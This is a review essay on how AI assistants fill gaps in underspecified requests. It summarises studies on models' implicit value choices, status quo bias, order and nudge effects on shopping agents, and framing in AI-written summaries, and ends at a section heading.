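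An assistant can also fill gaps in a request from the material in front of it. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents had to add a feature to a small program after the researchers had removed all six files that showed how earlier features worked. Those files would have shown, for instance, whether the program returns an item's ID as a number or as text. Without them, all four models defaulted to a number. The researchers counted an option as a default if an agent chose it in more than half of its sessions. This definition is useful because it doesn't depend on what anyone meant the agent to do.

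### Thirty everyday tasks

Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison with people, in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*. Implicit values are priorities that a task description doesn't state but that show in how someone completes the task. The researchers wrote 30 tasks that a user might give an assistant, chosen to bring out concerns such as privacy, money, diversity and the environment. Six models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic did each task 100 times, starting afresh each time, and 100 crowdworkers in the United States did the same tasks once.

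All six models differed from the people on 21 tasks, and at least some did on the other nine. At least some models also differed from one another on 27 tasks.

| Task | What the 100 people did | What the six models did |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a fruit basket for $50 at a farmers' market or $45 at a chain store | 76% chose the market | Claude always chose the market; the other five did so at most 5% of the time |
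| Work out a restaurant bill with tip | Tipped 19.1% on average | Averages ran from 9.0% (GPT-3.5) to 18.9% (Gemini 1.5) |
| Divide ten students into two study groups, given their test scores | The groups' average scores were 6.2 points apart | GPT-4o's groups were 4.6 apart; the others' were 17.2 to 28.0 apart |
| Buy a battery for $12.50 from a shop that sells customers' data or $15 from one that doesn't | 70% paid more | All six always paid more |
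| Choose among four flights, the greenest of which costs more | 28% took the greenest | Claude and Llama 3 took it about half the time; the others 0 to 17% |
| Make an email more professional when its signature quotes the Quran | 46% kept the quotation | Four models always or almost always kept it, Claude 27% of the time, Gemini never |

The models put strong students together in the study groups without being told to, and a teacher who received two lists of five might not realise that the assistant had made a choice about how to teach.

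The count of 21 tasks exaggerates how odd the models were. A significant difference here means that the two sets of answers have different spreads, which can happen even when the typical answers agree. Gemini's average tip was almost identical to people's but still counted as different, presumably because people's tips varied more. On the battery, every model did what most people did, but this counted as a difference because 30 people in 100 did something else.

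The human figures are also uncertain, because participants weren't spending real money. Arunasalam and colleagues warn that participants may have noticed the ethical point of a task and chosen whatever looked most virtuous. If so, real shoppers go to the farmers' market less than 76 per cent of the time, and the five models that preferred the chain store are closer to real behaviour than the table suggests.

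In a smaller follow-up, the researchers named a country in the request. Naming the United States raised the tips slightly, but every model still tipped below the usual 20 per cent. Naming Denmark or Japan lowered them slightly, although tipping is considered rude in Japan. The task asked for a total that included a tip, so the models followed it literally by adding one. A well-travelled person would probably have added nothing and explained why.

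Rewording the requests mostly changed little. Reordering the options changed the choices considerably (a position effect), but never brought any model's choices close to the people's.

Arunasalam and colleagues collected their main data in August and September 2024, so the particular leanings they found are probably out of date. Even within that study, Llama 2 never chose the greenest flight, while Llama 3 chose it about half the time. Later work with newer systems is therefore better evidence of whether assistants still bring priorities of their own than of whether they still make the same specific choices, such as which fruit to buy.

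Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, studied agents that click through websites themselves, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's Operator. They gave the agents 14 tasks, such as booking a flight from Chicago to Los Angeles, on copies they had built of shopping, flight, restaurant, car rental, hotel and property sites. When a request described the user's values, such as tradition or frugality, the agents used more of the sites' filters and often chose accordingly. When the request gave no values, the agents leaned towards frugality and conformity, which meant choosing cheap and popular options, and they tended to finish in as few steps as possible.

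That lean would matter to the traveller going to Berlin, since the cheapest popular flight may have a tight connection. But the evidence is thin. Only 55 runs without stated values were usable, about one for each pairing of agent and task, which is too few to show how firmly a given agent holds a given default. The researchers had also put discount and best-seller badges in six of the 14 tasks, which roughly halved the number of steps agents took, so the badges may explain some of the apparent frugality.

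### A preference for what already exists

People often prefer an option because it is the current one, a tendency called status quo bias. In October 2026 Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović published *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, which tested chatbots for this bias. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the researchers wrote more than 7,500 queries about cars, recipes, home heating and policy, and put each to at least six of 11 models, for a total of nearly 55,000 prompts.

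The controlled part of ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) was a set of policy questions. In one, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should have to pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1 per cent, and the chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

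The researchers combined four topics, three kinds of user and two phrasings into 24 scenarios. They ran each scenario with a trade-off of every size from 1 to 100 per cent, once with the plan as new and once with it already in place, so each model answered 4,800 prompts. Across six chatbots, the models advised going ahead 70 per cent of the time when the plan was already in place and 34 per cent when it was new. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2 per cent of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 behaved the same way.

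The researchers also report that the odds of approval were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. On average, the chatbots approved existing plans about twice as often (70% versus 34%), which gives odds only about 4.5 times higher, (70/30) ÷ (34/66). The larger figure presumably comes from comparing matched scenarios.

There may be good reasons to favor an existing policy. Somebody has already paid to set it up, people have adapted to it, and its side effects are known. Wynes thinks a preference for the status quo could be good in other fields, such as proven medical advice. But the staffer said nothing about set-up costs or side effects. The chatbot gave them weight on its own, enough to reverse the advice in the turbine case.

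A tendency to say no could also explain that pair of answers, since the chatbot in effect says no first to starting the pause and then to ending it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments on moral dilemmas in which models favoured inaction more strongly than people did and, unlike people, were swayed by whether a question called for a yes or a no. Separating a preference for existing policies from a preference for the word "no" would require asking both "should we keep it?" and "should we repeal it?"

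Outside policy the results are much weaker. The researchers found no strong sign of status quo bias in suggestions for recipes or home heating. Of the suggested recipes, 40 per cent were vegetarian or vegan, and 21 per cent of the heating suggestions were heat pumps. The chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a pretend user whose old car was electric, but the researchers call this result tentative. Chatbots also recommended electric cars more often to a user from Norway, where sales are high, than to one from Canada. In both countries, electric cars made up a smaller share of recommendations than of actual sales. The claim that chatbots hesitate to recommend change is therefore well supported for policy advice but mostly unproven for cooking and home heating.

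### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Companies that build products on a language model can also leave things out of their instructions. Suppose a developer tells a trip adviser to be friendly and not to make bookings, but doesn't mention visas. A customer then asks for a seven-day trip to China in July. Yang and colleagues wanted to know how often the model would supply what the developer had left out.

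They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They kept a requirement if at least one of three human judges thought it important. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements and omitted the other ten. In 41.1 per cent of cases the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time.

The models did best on format, at 70.7 per cent, and worst on requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning about the weather, at 22.9 per cent. Success on format need not involve inferring anything about the developer, since a model that opens every answer with a summary will satisfy any developer who wanted summaries. The weather warning is closer to what Lieber's servant did when he worked out where to buy the meat, because the model has to notice something about the particular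 case.

These defaults also change when the model is updated, so someone who had learned to predict their effects would have to relearn them every few months. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 per cent less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text, and 14 per cent less likely to mention customer support, when the prompt asked for neither. Across updates in two model families, accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent on 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones.

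Stating every requirement in a request can make an assistant less accurate. When Yang and colleagues tried prompts with up to 19 requirements, accuracy fell by as much as 19 per cent as the list grew, because the models struggled to follow so many at once. Lieber's housekeeper also ran into trouble when she tried to state everything, even though her servant understood her perfectly well.

### One reading, again and again

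*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) shows that repeating a request often fails to reveal that it is underspecified, because the assistant may make the same assumption each time. One example is a request for a program that finds the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and words. For a list containing 3, 7.5 and "pear", the answer could be 7.5, or 3 if only whole numbers count, or "pear" if the program sorts alphabetically. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote a program that returned the largest number of any kind, but the author of the task had wanted the largest whole number.

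Richter and Papadakis tested three models on MBPP, a set of 378 beginner programming tasks, using versions that other researchers had rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They asked each model for ten programs per task, ran them all on the same test inputs, and treated programs that gave the same outputs as following the same interpretation of the task. On 50.3 to 73.0 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw, all ten programs followed the same interpretation.

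A model can give ten matching answers and still sometimes read the request differently. If it produces some other reading with probability *p* each time, the chance of never seeing that reading in ten tries is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, or about 5 per cent for *p* = 0.26. With 25 tries, the share of tasks with only one reading fell to between 23.8 and 61.6 per cent. Pushing the risk of missing an alternative below 1 per cent would take about 300 tries per task, whereas an ordinary user asks once. Richter and Papadakis put the cost of those tries at over $391 for the whole set.

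Settling on one reading does no harm if it is the intended one, but the models settled on a wrong one on 23 to 55 per cent of the flawed MBPP tasks, compared with about one in ten for most of the original descriptions. Some developers have built systems that ask a clarifying question when sampled programs give different results. On the tasks where the models settled on a wrong reading, the programs give the same results, so such a system delivers the wrong program without asking.

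The models may well be able to produce the other readings. Hou and Tang gave four models puzzles with two to six correct solutions and told them that any correct solution would do. With six solutions and 32 tries, a model choosing at random would give its most frequent answer about 26 per cent of the time, but the four models gave theirs 58 to 72 per cent of the time. When extra clues left only one solution, the models found it 95 to 100 per cent of the time on average, even when it was one they rarely gave otherwise. In those puzzles the default was a preference among answers that the model could reach, and it changed when the researchers reordered the values listed in the puzzle.

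A second opinion from another company's model helps less than one might expect. In Hou and Tang's main test, pairs of models shared a default on 63 to 81 per cent of these puzzles, compared with about 30 per cent expected by chance. Two models with the same default may still differ significantly, for example if one chooses the chain store 95 per cent of the time and the other 100 per cent. Hou and Tang's result is therefore compatible with that of Arunasalam and colleagues, whose models differed from one another on 27 of 30 tasks. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) also reports signs that models' values are converging in everyday dilemmas, though it relies on forced choices and a small set of models.

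An assistant could warn the user that it is making an assumption. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examined how agents that search the web and write research reports respond to incomplete questions. Some answered without recognising that anything was missing, some stated an assumption and went on, and some asked the user for clarification. Agents that noticed the gap usually made an assumption rather than asking. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was among the agents that stated their assumptions more often. Answers with stated assumptions were no better and sometimes worse, perhaps because agents notice mainly the gaps that are hardest to fill. Stating an assumption still lets the user correct it.

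An assistant's assumptions matter more when it can spend money or accept appointments. According to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), leading models systematically fail to distinguish cases where a user's stated preferences determine an action from cases where they don't. An assistant built on such a model might book one of thirty acceptable flights and tell the traveller that it followed her preferences, even though she had expressed none on most points.

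### Defaults that people want, dispute or reject

Some defaults suit nearly everyone, some suit one group of users and not another, and some suit hardly anyone. Nearly every traveller would want a flight that lands before the meeting. Participants in Arunasalam and colleagues' study split almost evenly on whether to keep a Quran quotation in an email signature, so about half would have done the opposite of whatever an assistant chose. The same study asked people and models to rank eight emails in an inbox. The people never gave high priority to emails unrelated to work, and few would have wanted an assistant to do so, but the models did at varying rates, from 15 to 100 per cent for an invitation to catch up over coffee.

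All three kinds of default can look alike in a model's output. Every model chose to pay extra for the battery, as most people did. No model ever suggested English as the next language for a Spanish speaker to learn, though 56 per cent of people did. The models were unanimous in both cases, and only the human answers show that they went against the majority in the second. Richter and Papadakis make the same point about code, where nobody can tell from the programs alone whether a model has settled on the reading the user intended.

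Comparing models with people is a good way to find defaults that few people would choose. It is much less good at separating a default that everyone accepts from one that suits only some, because people can choose one option without minding the other. The 30 people who bought the cheaper battery may have been short of money, or they may not have minded which shop they used. Arunasalam and colleagues asked for people's choices but not how strongly they felt about them, which determines whether the default harms those 30 people.

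The other studies are weaker evidence of what most users want. In Yang and colleagues' test, a requirement could count even if only one judge in three thought it important, so meeting it may please only a minority. Each programming task has one intended reading, so the results can show that a model misjudged what that author meant, but not how many other people would have meant the same thing. The Waterloo policy figures compare chatbots with themselves, which shows that their advice is inconsistent but doesn't show which of the conflicting advice users would endorse.

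### Would matching the average person be neutral?

A developer worried that models depart from people could try to make them match, but neither of the two ways to do this works very well. Suppose 100 users ask for a fruit basket and, as in the study, 76 of them would have gone to the farmers' market. An assistant that always follows the majority gives 24 people the wrong basket, and the chain store loses every sale. An assistant that chooses the market at random 76 per cent of the time is more nearly neutral between the shops, because it preserves each one's expected share of the sales, but it serves customers worse, giving about 36 of them the wrong basket (2 × 0.76 × 0.24 ≈ 0.36).

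Arunasalam and colleagues reject the second method for this reason. They argue that if 60 per cent of people would choose the greener product, an assistant should find out whether its user buys green products, rather than choose the greener one with 60 per cent probability. Even if a model's choices had the same distribution as people's, they would not be convinced that it was aligned with people, because an assistant works for an individual.

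The average also depends on who is counted. Participants in the United States tipped 19.1 per cent, and an assistant that used that figure as its default would embarrass users in Tokyo. Earlier defaults affect the average too. American employees were much more likely to join a savings plan when their employer enrolled them automatically, so what the average employee does partly reflects the employer's choice of default.

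Electric cars raise another difficulty, the choice of baseline. The University of Waterloo finds that the chatbots' recommendations of electric cars lag behind current sales. An assistant that matched sales exactly would pass that comparison, but it would also keep the market where it is, at least among buyers who follow its advice. Wynes objects to this as well, since he thinks emissions need to fall faster than present habits allow. Someone who thinks governments already push electric cars too hard would object from the other direction. Matching current behaviour is neutral only if current behaviour is the right baseline, and these two people disagree about what the baseline should be.

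Fitting the default to the individual avoids some of this, and it seems right for purchases. A self-described environmentalist probably wants her assistant to book the greener flight. But fitting answers to the individual is a problem when the request is for information. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), which tested models' environmental attitudes, found that their answers shifted to mirror a user's stated ideological position. If the environmentalist and her neighbour both want a plain account of a carbon tax, and the assistant describes the tax more favourably to her, it gives them different answers to the same request.

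## What difference do order and a preselected option make?

When several options fit a request, an assistant has to list one first, and it may also preselect one. The cafeteria argument assumes that this influences people, and experiments show how much. In the example of the flight to Berlin, the traveller could be influenced if she chooses from a list the assistant wrote, and the assistant could be influenced if it chooses for her from a list a booking site wrote.

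### People and preselected options

People tend to keep a preselected option. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice, such as whether to become an organ donor. In choices between two options, preselecting one raised the share of people who chose it by 27 percentage points on average.

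That figure is the difference between the results under two opposite defaults. A form with nothing ticked would presumably give a result between the two. If that result were halfway, each default would move about 14 people in 100.

The results behind the average also varied widely. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear gain for the preselected option, ten showed no clear effect and two showed a clear loss. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases than for environmental choices, and better when people took the default as advice or as something they already had. An assistant's defaults could therefore have a strong effect, since a traveller who asks it to find a flight is asking for advice. In the experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*, defaults had an advantage when people had to decide quickly, but little or none when they had longer.

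Researchers disagree about how far to trust figures like these, because journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones. Mertens and colleagues estimated the average effect of nudges of all kinds at 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that corrects for unpublished results and got 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got between −0.01 and 0.08. According to Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, a later synthesis of 14 meta-analyses also found a small average effect that was indistinguishable from zero after correction.

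*Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that nudges in academic journals raised uptake by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points in 126 trials by two "nudge units", teams that test such measures for governments. Those trials covered 23 million people.

The evidence for defaults holds up better than the evidence for most nudges, and Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as an exception to their conclusion. Jachimowicz and colleagues found a default effect of 0.68 standard deviations. When they checked for missing studies, they found signs that large effects rather than small ones were missing, though they warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* puts the default effect at 0.58, with a margin of error from 0.17 to 1.00. But Maier and colleagues found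 inconclusive evidence for nudges that change the structure of a choice, a group that includes defaults.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that averaging such different studies is meaningless, with or without a correction. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) likewise argues that one average can't describe any particular nudge. This criticism seems right, and it also applies to the 27 points, which are good evidence that defaults often matter a great deal but poor evidence of how many travellers would keep a particular preselected hotel.

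Order has a less predictable effect on people. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, cite experiments in which the first of two items had an advantage of around 30 per cent, and others in which the later item did better. In their own test, 30 people each made 50 choices between two similar products, and the product a person viewed first gained 4 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a test of this size. None of these participants was reading an assistant's answer, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a traveller does with a list of three flights.

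### A game with hidden prizes

To compare models with people, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave eight language models a game that psychologists had run with human players. The player picks one of several baskets, each holding unknown numbers of different prizes. She knows what each kind of prize is worth, but loses two points each time she checks how many of one kind a basket holds. In half of the games, she can first accept a default basket, the one with the most prizes in total. This basket is a good choice if all prizes are worth about the same, but can be a bad one if one kind is worth far more than the rest.

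People ended up with this basket 51 per cent of the time when it wasn't offered and 88 per cent of the time when it was the default. With that default, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku took it almost every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 33 to 99 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took it about 90 per cent of the time, much like people.

In another version, the game suggested one of six baskets at random before the player chose. People took the suggestion 37 per cent of the time, while the models took it between 62 and 99 per cent of the time. When the game instead suggested an extra basket after the player had chosen, people switched 34 per cent of the time, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini switched only about half as often. "Hypersensitive" therefore describes most of the models on most of the nudges.

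Much of this doesn't show in the final scores. Without a default, GPT-4o Mini earned 143 points, fewer than the 150 expected from picking at random. With a default it earned 180, slightly more than people did, because the default usually pointed to a good basket and the model simply took it. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* reports that the same compliance led models to low scores when a nudge pointed to a bad basket.

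Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them games that people had played, did not remove the sensitivity. All eight models are now old. In the June 2026 version of *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep et al. found that some newer reasoning models came close to people in some set-ups, but they did so inconsistently and used a lot of computing.

### Eight products on a page

The effect of position is easier to study when the assistant is shopping. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They gave three models a deliberately underspecified request, to buy a good one for a person who had given no particular requirements. For each of eight kinds of product, from staplers to washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the page, each time shuffling the products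 and randomly altering their prices, ratings, review counts and badges.

They then fitted a standard model of choice. Each product *j* has a score *U*, which adds up the effects of its price, rating, position and so on, and the chance that the agent buys it is

P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / [exp(*U*₁) + … + exp(*U*₈)].

Two products with equal scores sell equally often, and one extra point of score multiplies a product's weight in the formula by about 2.7. If position had no effect, eight identical products would each get 12.5 per cent of purchases. The first two columns of figures below are calculated by putting the published estimates into the formula. The last column gives the price increase that a place in the top row offsets.

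| Model | Best place for an identical product | Worst place | Price rise offset by the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | top row, second: 27% | bottom row, first: 3% | 113% |
| GPT-4.1 | top row, first: 37% | bottom row, third: 4% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | top row, third: 20% | bottom row, second: 6% | 17% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was thus as likely to buy a product in the top row as the same product in the bottom row at less than half the price. All three models favoured the top row but differed on which columns they favoured, so no single position is best for every agent.

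Allouah and colleagues also told the models not to let position influence them. The instruction made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and only weakened the effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Position also mattered when the models got the products as a ranked text list with no images. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first entry, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third.

A model update can reverse the effect of row position. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. By the same formula, a product in the top row had 7 per cent less weight than one in the bottom row under the preview version, but 80 per cent more under the release. The best-selling office lamp and toilet paper also changed, although the shop stocked the same goods.

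The closest thing in the shop to a preselected option was an "Overall Pick" badge, which the researchers assigned at random. For a product that an agent would otherwise buy 10 per cent of the time, the badge raised that rate to 20 per cent with GPT-4.1, 24 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### When two options tie

Order matters most when little else separates the options. In the experiment by Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 17 models chose between two products open in separate browser tabs. When the products differed in price and rating, only four models showed a clear order effect, though for one of them, GPT-4.1 Nano, the first product gained 89 points. When the researchers gave both products the same rating and price, 13 models showed a clear order effect, mostly favouring the product they viewed second. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lean towards the second product grew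 from 2 points to 47.

Comparing those 47 points with the 4 points for people would be unfair, because the human participants saw only the pairs that differed. They too might have relied on order if the products had tied.

Nudges allow a fairer comparison between people and models. When a line of text under one product described it as, for example, recommended by experts or a best seller, people's choices shifted by about 10 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 37. The effect of expert recommendations nearly disappeared when the instructions mentioned that the user did not trust them. These cues can therefore have the most influence when the user hasn't stated a relevant preference.

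In hotel bookings, the effect of a bias can range from trivial to decisive, depending on the choice. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose 240 times between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel with different views, floors, extras and prices. Some small models took the first room regardless of what it offered. Larger models weighed the features sensibly but still had a weaker order bias.

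The published estimates give a rough money value for that bias. Offered two identical rooms, Gemini 3.1 Pro would take the first more than 90 per cent of the time. The rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night, and a discount of HK$100 to HK$150 on the second would make the model equally likely to choose either. Llama 3.3 70B would take the first room almost as often, but the discount would have to be between HK$660 and HK$960. GPT-4o leaned slightly towards the second room.

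For Gemini 3.1 Pro, order would hardly affect the choice between a cheap room and an expensive one, but it would almost entirely determine the choice between two rooms that the model otherwise rates equally. An assistant with thirty acceptable flights to Berlin will often have to choose between such equally rated options.

### The sentence next to a prefilled number

Assistants also encounter defaults as prefilled values in forms. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested seven models on two four-player games. In one, each player takes 0 to 30 tokens from a shared pool, and each token is worth less as the group takes more. In the other, each player contributes 0 to 30 tokens, and everyone loses their contribution unless the total reaches 60.

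The researchers prefilled a number and presented it in one of four ways. They measured how much more likely the model was to give that number than when the form was blank. The table shows the average increase in percentage points.

| How the sentence presented the number | Taking from the pool | Contributing |
|---|---|---|
| preselected, can be changed | 53 | 41 |
| prefilled, keep it or choose another | 70 | 43 |
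| shown by default, select whatever you prefer | 42 | 15 |
| suggested by the system | 70 | 32 |

Every sentence left the player free to choose another number, and the one that stressed this freedom most had the weakest pull towards the prefilled number in both games. A single model could vary much more than the averages. When the prefilled number was 26, which no sensible strategy for the pool leads to, Qwen3.5 9B gave it a probability of 27 per cent under the first sentence, 90 per cent under the second and zero under the third. The pull was also weaker when the model had three numbers to choose from instead of 31.

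Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that the wording matters more than the choice of model. Their figures support this better for the first game than for the second, where GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 barely responded to the default under any wording while Llama 3.3 mostly followed it. The figures do show convincingly that no model has a fixed degree of resistance to defaults, so a tester who tries one wording learns only about that wording. The experiment excluded Claude and Gemini because it needed models whose answer probabilities are available, and it tested a single decision with no written reasoning.

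### Whose preference the assistant passes on

An assistant with no preference among the acceptable flights still has to buy one. If its choice depends on a flight's position in the list, the booking site's ordering determines which flight the traveller gets, and the company that runs the site may have chosen that ordering for its own reasons. This complicates the comparison between the assistant and Weber's official, who sets aside his own leanings to carry out an order. Where the traveller gave no instruction, an assistant without leanings can end up following the company's preferences. The traveller may then keep the flight because the assistant selected it, so the site's ordering influences her even though she never sees the site.

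Sellers who pay for sponsorship usually get a better place on the page as well as a "Sponsored" label. Allouah and colleagues found that the label alone slightly reduced sales. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the shopping agent, it cut a product's share of purchases from 10 per cent to 8.9. If sponsorship also moves the product from the bottom row to the top, their estimates imply that its share rises to about 25 per cent.

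Sellers can profit from such habits without deceiving anyone, and a human shopper could see nothing wrong with the page. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh call changes in presentation "mecha-nudging" if they influence AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people. They looked for signs of it in more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers.

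A developer can reduce the site's influence on the choice by having software shuffle the options before the model reads them, and Reusens and colleagues recommend randomising the order. Shuffling removes any bias from the site's ordering, but not any preference the model has. Allouah and colleagues shuffled the products in every trial, yet Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit watch 45 per cent of the time, against about 25 per cent for the other two models, and some brands of stapler never sold.

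### Three hotels in random order

Shuffling also works for lists that people read, within limits. Suppose an assistant shows 600 travellers the same three hotels, the Adler, the Blume and the Castell. The travellers have no preference of their own, and they choose the first hotel listed 50 per cent of the time, the second 30 per cent and the third 20 per cent.

In alphabetical order the Adler gets 300 guests, the Blume 180 and the Castell 120. The Adler has two and a half times as many guests as the Castell because of its name, though nobody intended this. If the assistant instead randomises the order for each traveller, every hotel is in each place a third of the time, so its expected share is (50 + 30 + 20) / 3 = 33.3 per cent, or 200 guests. Chance will usually move the actual numbers by no more than about 25 guests either way.

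Each traveller needs a separate random order. If the developer drew one order at the start and kept it, one hotel would still get 300 guests every time, because of luck instead of alphabetical order. Random ordering also doesn't help a fourth hotel that the assistant left off the list.

Randomising the order evens out the advantage of being listed first across 600 travellers, but each traveller is still two and a half times as likely to book the first hotel on her list as the third. This is fair to the hotels, at least if equal shares are the right baseline, but the traveller gains only the assurance that nobody chose which hotel her list would favour.

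Now suppose the Castell is the best of the three for nearly everyone, perhaps because it is quieter at the same price.

| Order of the list | Adler | Blume | Castell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| Drawn afresh for each traveller | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Castell, Adler, Blume | 180 | 120 | 300 |

A random order sends 100 more travellers to a noisier hotel for the same money than a list that puts the Castell, the better hotel, first. If the three hotels really are equally good, shuffling them doesn't make the travellers worse off. The developer therefore has to know whether the hotels are equally good before deciding to shuffle, and that takes a judgment about what makes a hotel good.

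## How can an accurate answer still favour one side?

Many requests ask for an explanation instead of a list, so there is nothing to shuffle. Suppose a user asks an assistant for a plain account of a proposed carbon tax, and the assistant has six accurate facts to draw on:

1. The tax would add 8 cents to a litre of petrol.
2. The average household would pay €300 a year in tax.
3. Every household would get a refund of €280 a year.
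4. Six in ten households would come out ahead.
5. Rural households would lose €150 a year on average, even after the refund.
6. A rival bill would cut emissions by as much through stricter standards for new cars.

The assistant might write: "Six in ten households would come out ahead under the carbon tax, since each would get €280 back. Petrol would cost 8 cents more a litre, the average household would pay €300 a year, and rural households would lose €150 on balance." Or it might write: "Rural households would lose €150 a year under the carbon tax, which would add 8 cents to a litre of petrol. The average household would pay €300 and get €280 back, and six in ten would come out ahead."

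Both accounts give facts 1 to 5 and get every figure right. They differ in emphasis, which is how much weight each gives to the same facts. Someone reading in a hurry may remember the winners from one account and the losers from the other. But a reader who distrusts the emphasis can correct for it, because even the account that opens with rural losses includes the fact that most households gain.

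She has no such chance when the assistant leaves something out. Neither account mentions the rival bill, so she compares the tax with doing nothing and not with the bill's stricter car standards. She can't complain that the assistant dismissed the bill too quickly, because she doesn't know it exists. Leaving out one fact can also make the others misleading. An account without the refund would correctly report that the average household pays €300 a year, but that household loses only €20 after the refund.

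### Summaries with an angle

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, measured how often AI summaries are framed, meaning that they steer the reader towards one interpretation through loaded words, blame, or what they stress and omit. They used BBC News articles, each with a one-sentence summary by a person, and 15,499 summaries of such articles by 27 AI systems. One article covered a study that had found donkey, water buffalo and goat in South African burgers and sausages. The person who summarised it reported that finding and credited the study. An AI system instead wrote that a growing scandal over meat products had hit the country.

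Three OpenAI models labelled each summary as framed or not framed by majority vote. Experts then checked 320 of the labels. They agreed with 77.8 per cent of the "framed" labels, but judged 16.3 per cent of the summaries labelled "not framed" to be framed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these rates to correct their totals. For example, if the models label 60 out of 100 summaries as framed, the corrected rate is 60 × 0.778 + 40 × 0.163, or about 53 per cent.

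Human summaries of political news were framed at roughly the same rate, the highest of the six topics. The lowest human rate was 31 per cent, for health and science. Nearly all the larger models exceeded the human rate in politics, and many exceeded it in health and science, where readers would least expect framing. Smaller models often fell below the human rate, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation. Models with extra training on these BBC summaries produced framed summaries less often than the same models without it, by 8 to 19 percentage points.

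The systems date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current assistants. The experts also checked only machine-written summaries, and the correction assumes that the labelling models make the same mistakes on human-written ones. More importantly for neutrality, the label doesn't record which side a frame helps. A system could frame half of its political summaries against the government and half against the opposition. The study is good evidence that accurate summaries often carry an interpretation, but it doesn't show that they favour a party.

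In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) crudely measured how summaries change the sentiment of their sources. Four small or older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model classified every source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, the summary's class differed from its source's in 21.86 per cent of cases. With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so shoppers would see less praise than the reviewers had given. Changes between positive and negative were rare.

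Some of these changes may have been improvements. One reviewer called a tablet fun, light and useful for the price but was returning it because it had too little storage. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary kept the complaints, the return and some of the praise. The classifier labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, but a shopper might find the summary a fair guide to the reviewer's conclusion.

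Alessa and colleagues also split each source into three parts and found that 5.94 per cent of summaries were noticeably closer to the beginning than to the middle. They then tested 18 remedies for these problems and for factual errors, and those aimed at framing helped very little. On the product reviews, making Llama 3 8B less likely to use negative words cut the share of changed classes from 14.5 to 13.6 per cent but raised the share of summaries that leaned on the opening from 7 to 18.4 per cent. Telling the same model to be an unbiased summariser lowered the share of changed classes from 21.9 to 21 per cent for news interviews and raised it slightly for reviews.

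### Edits that change the argument

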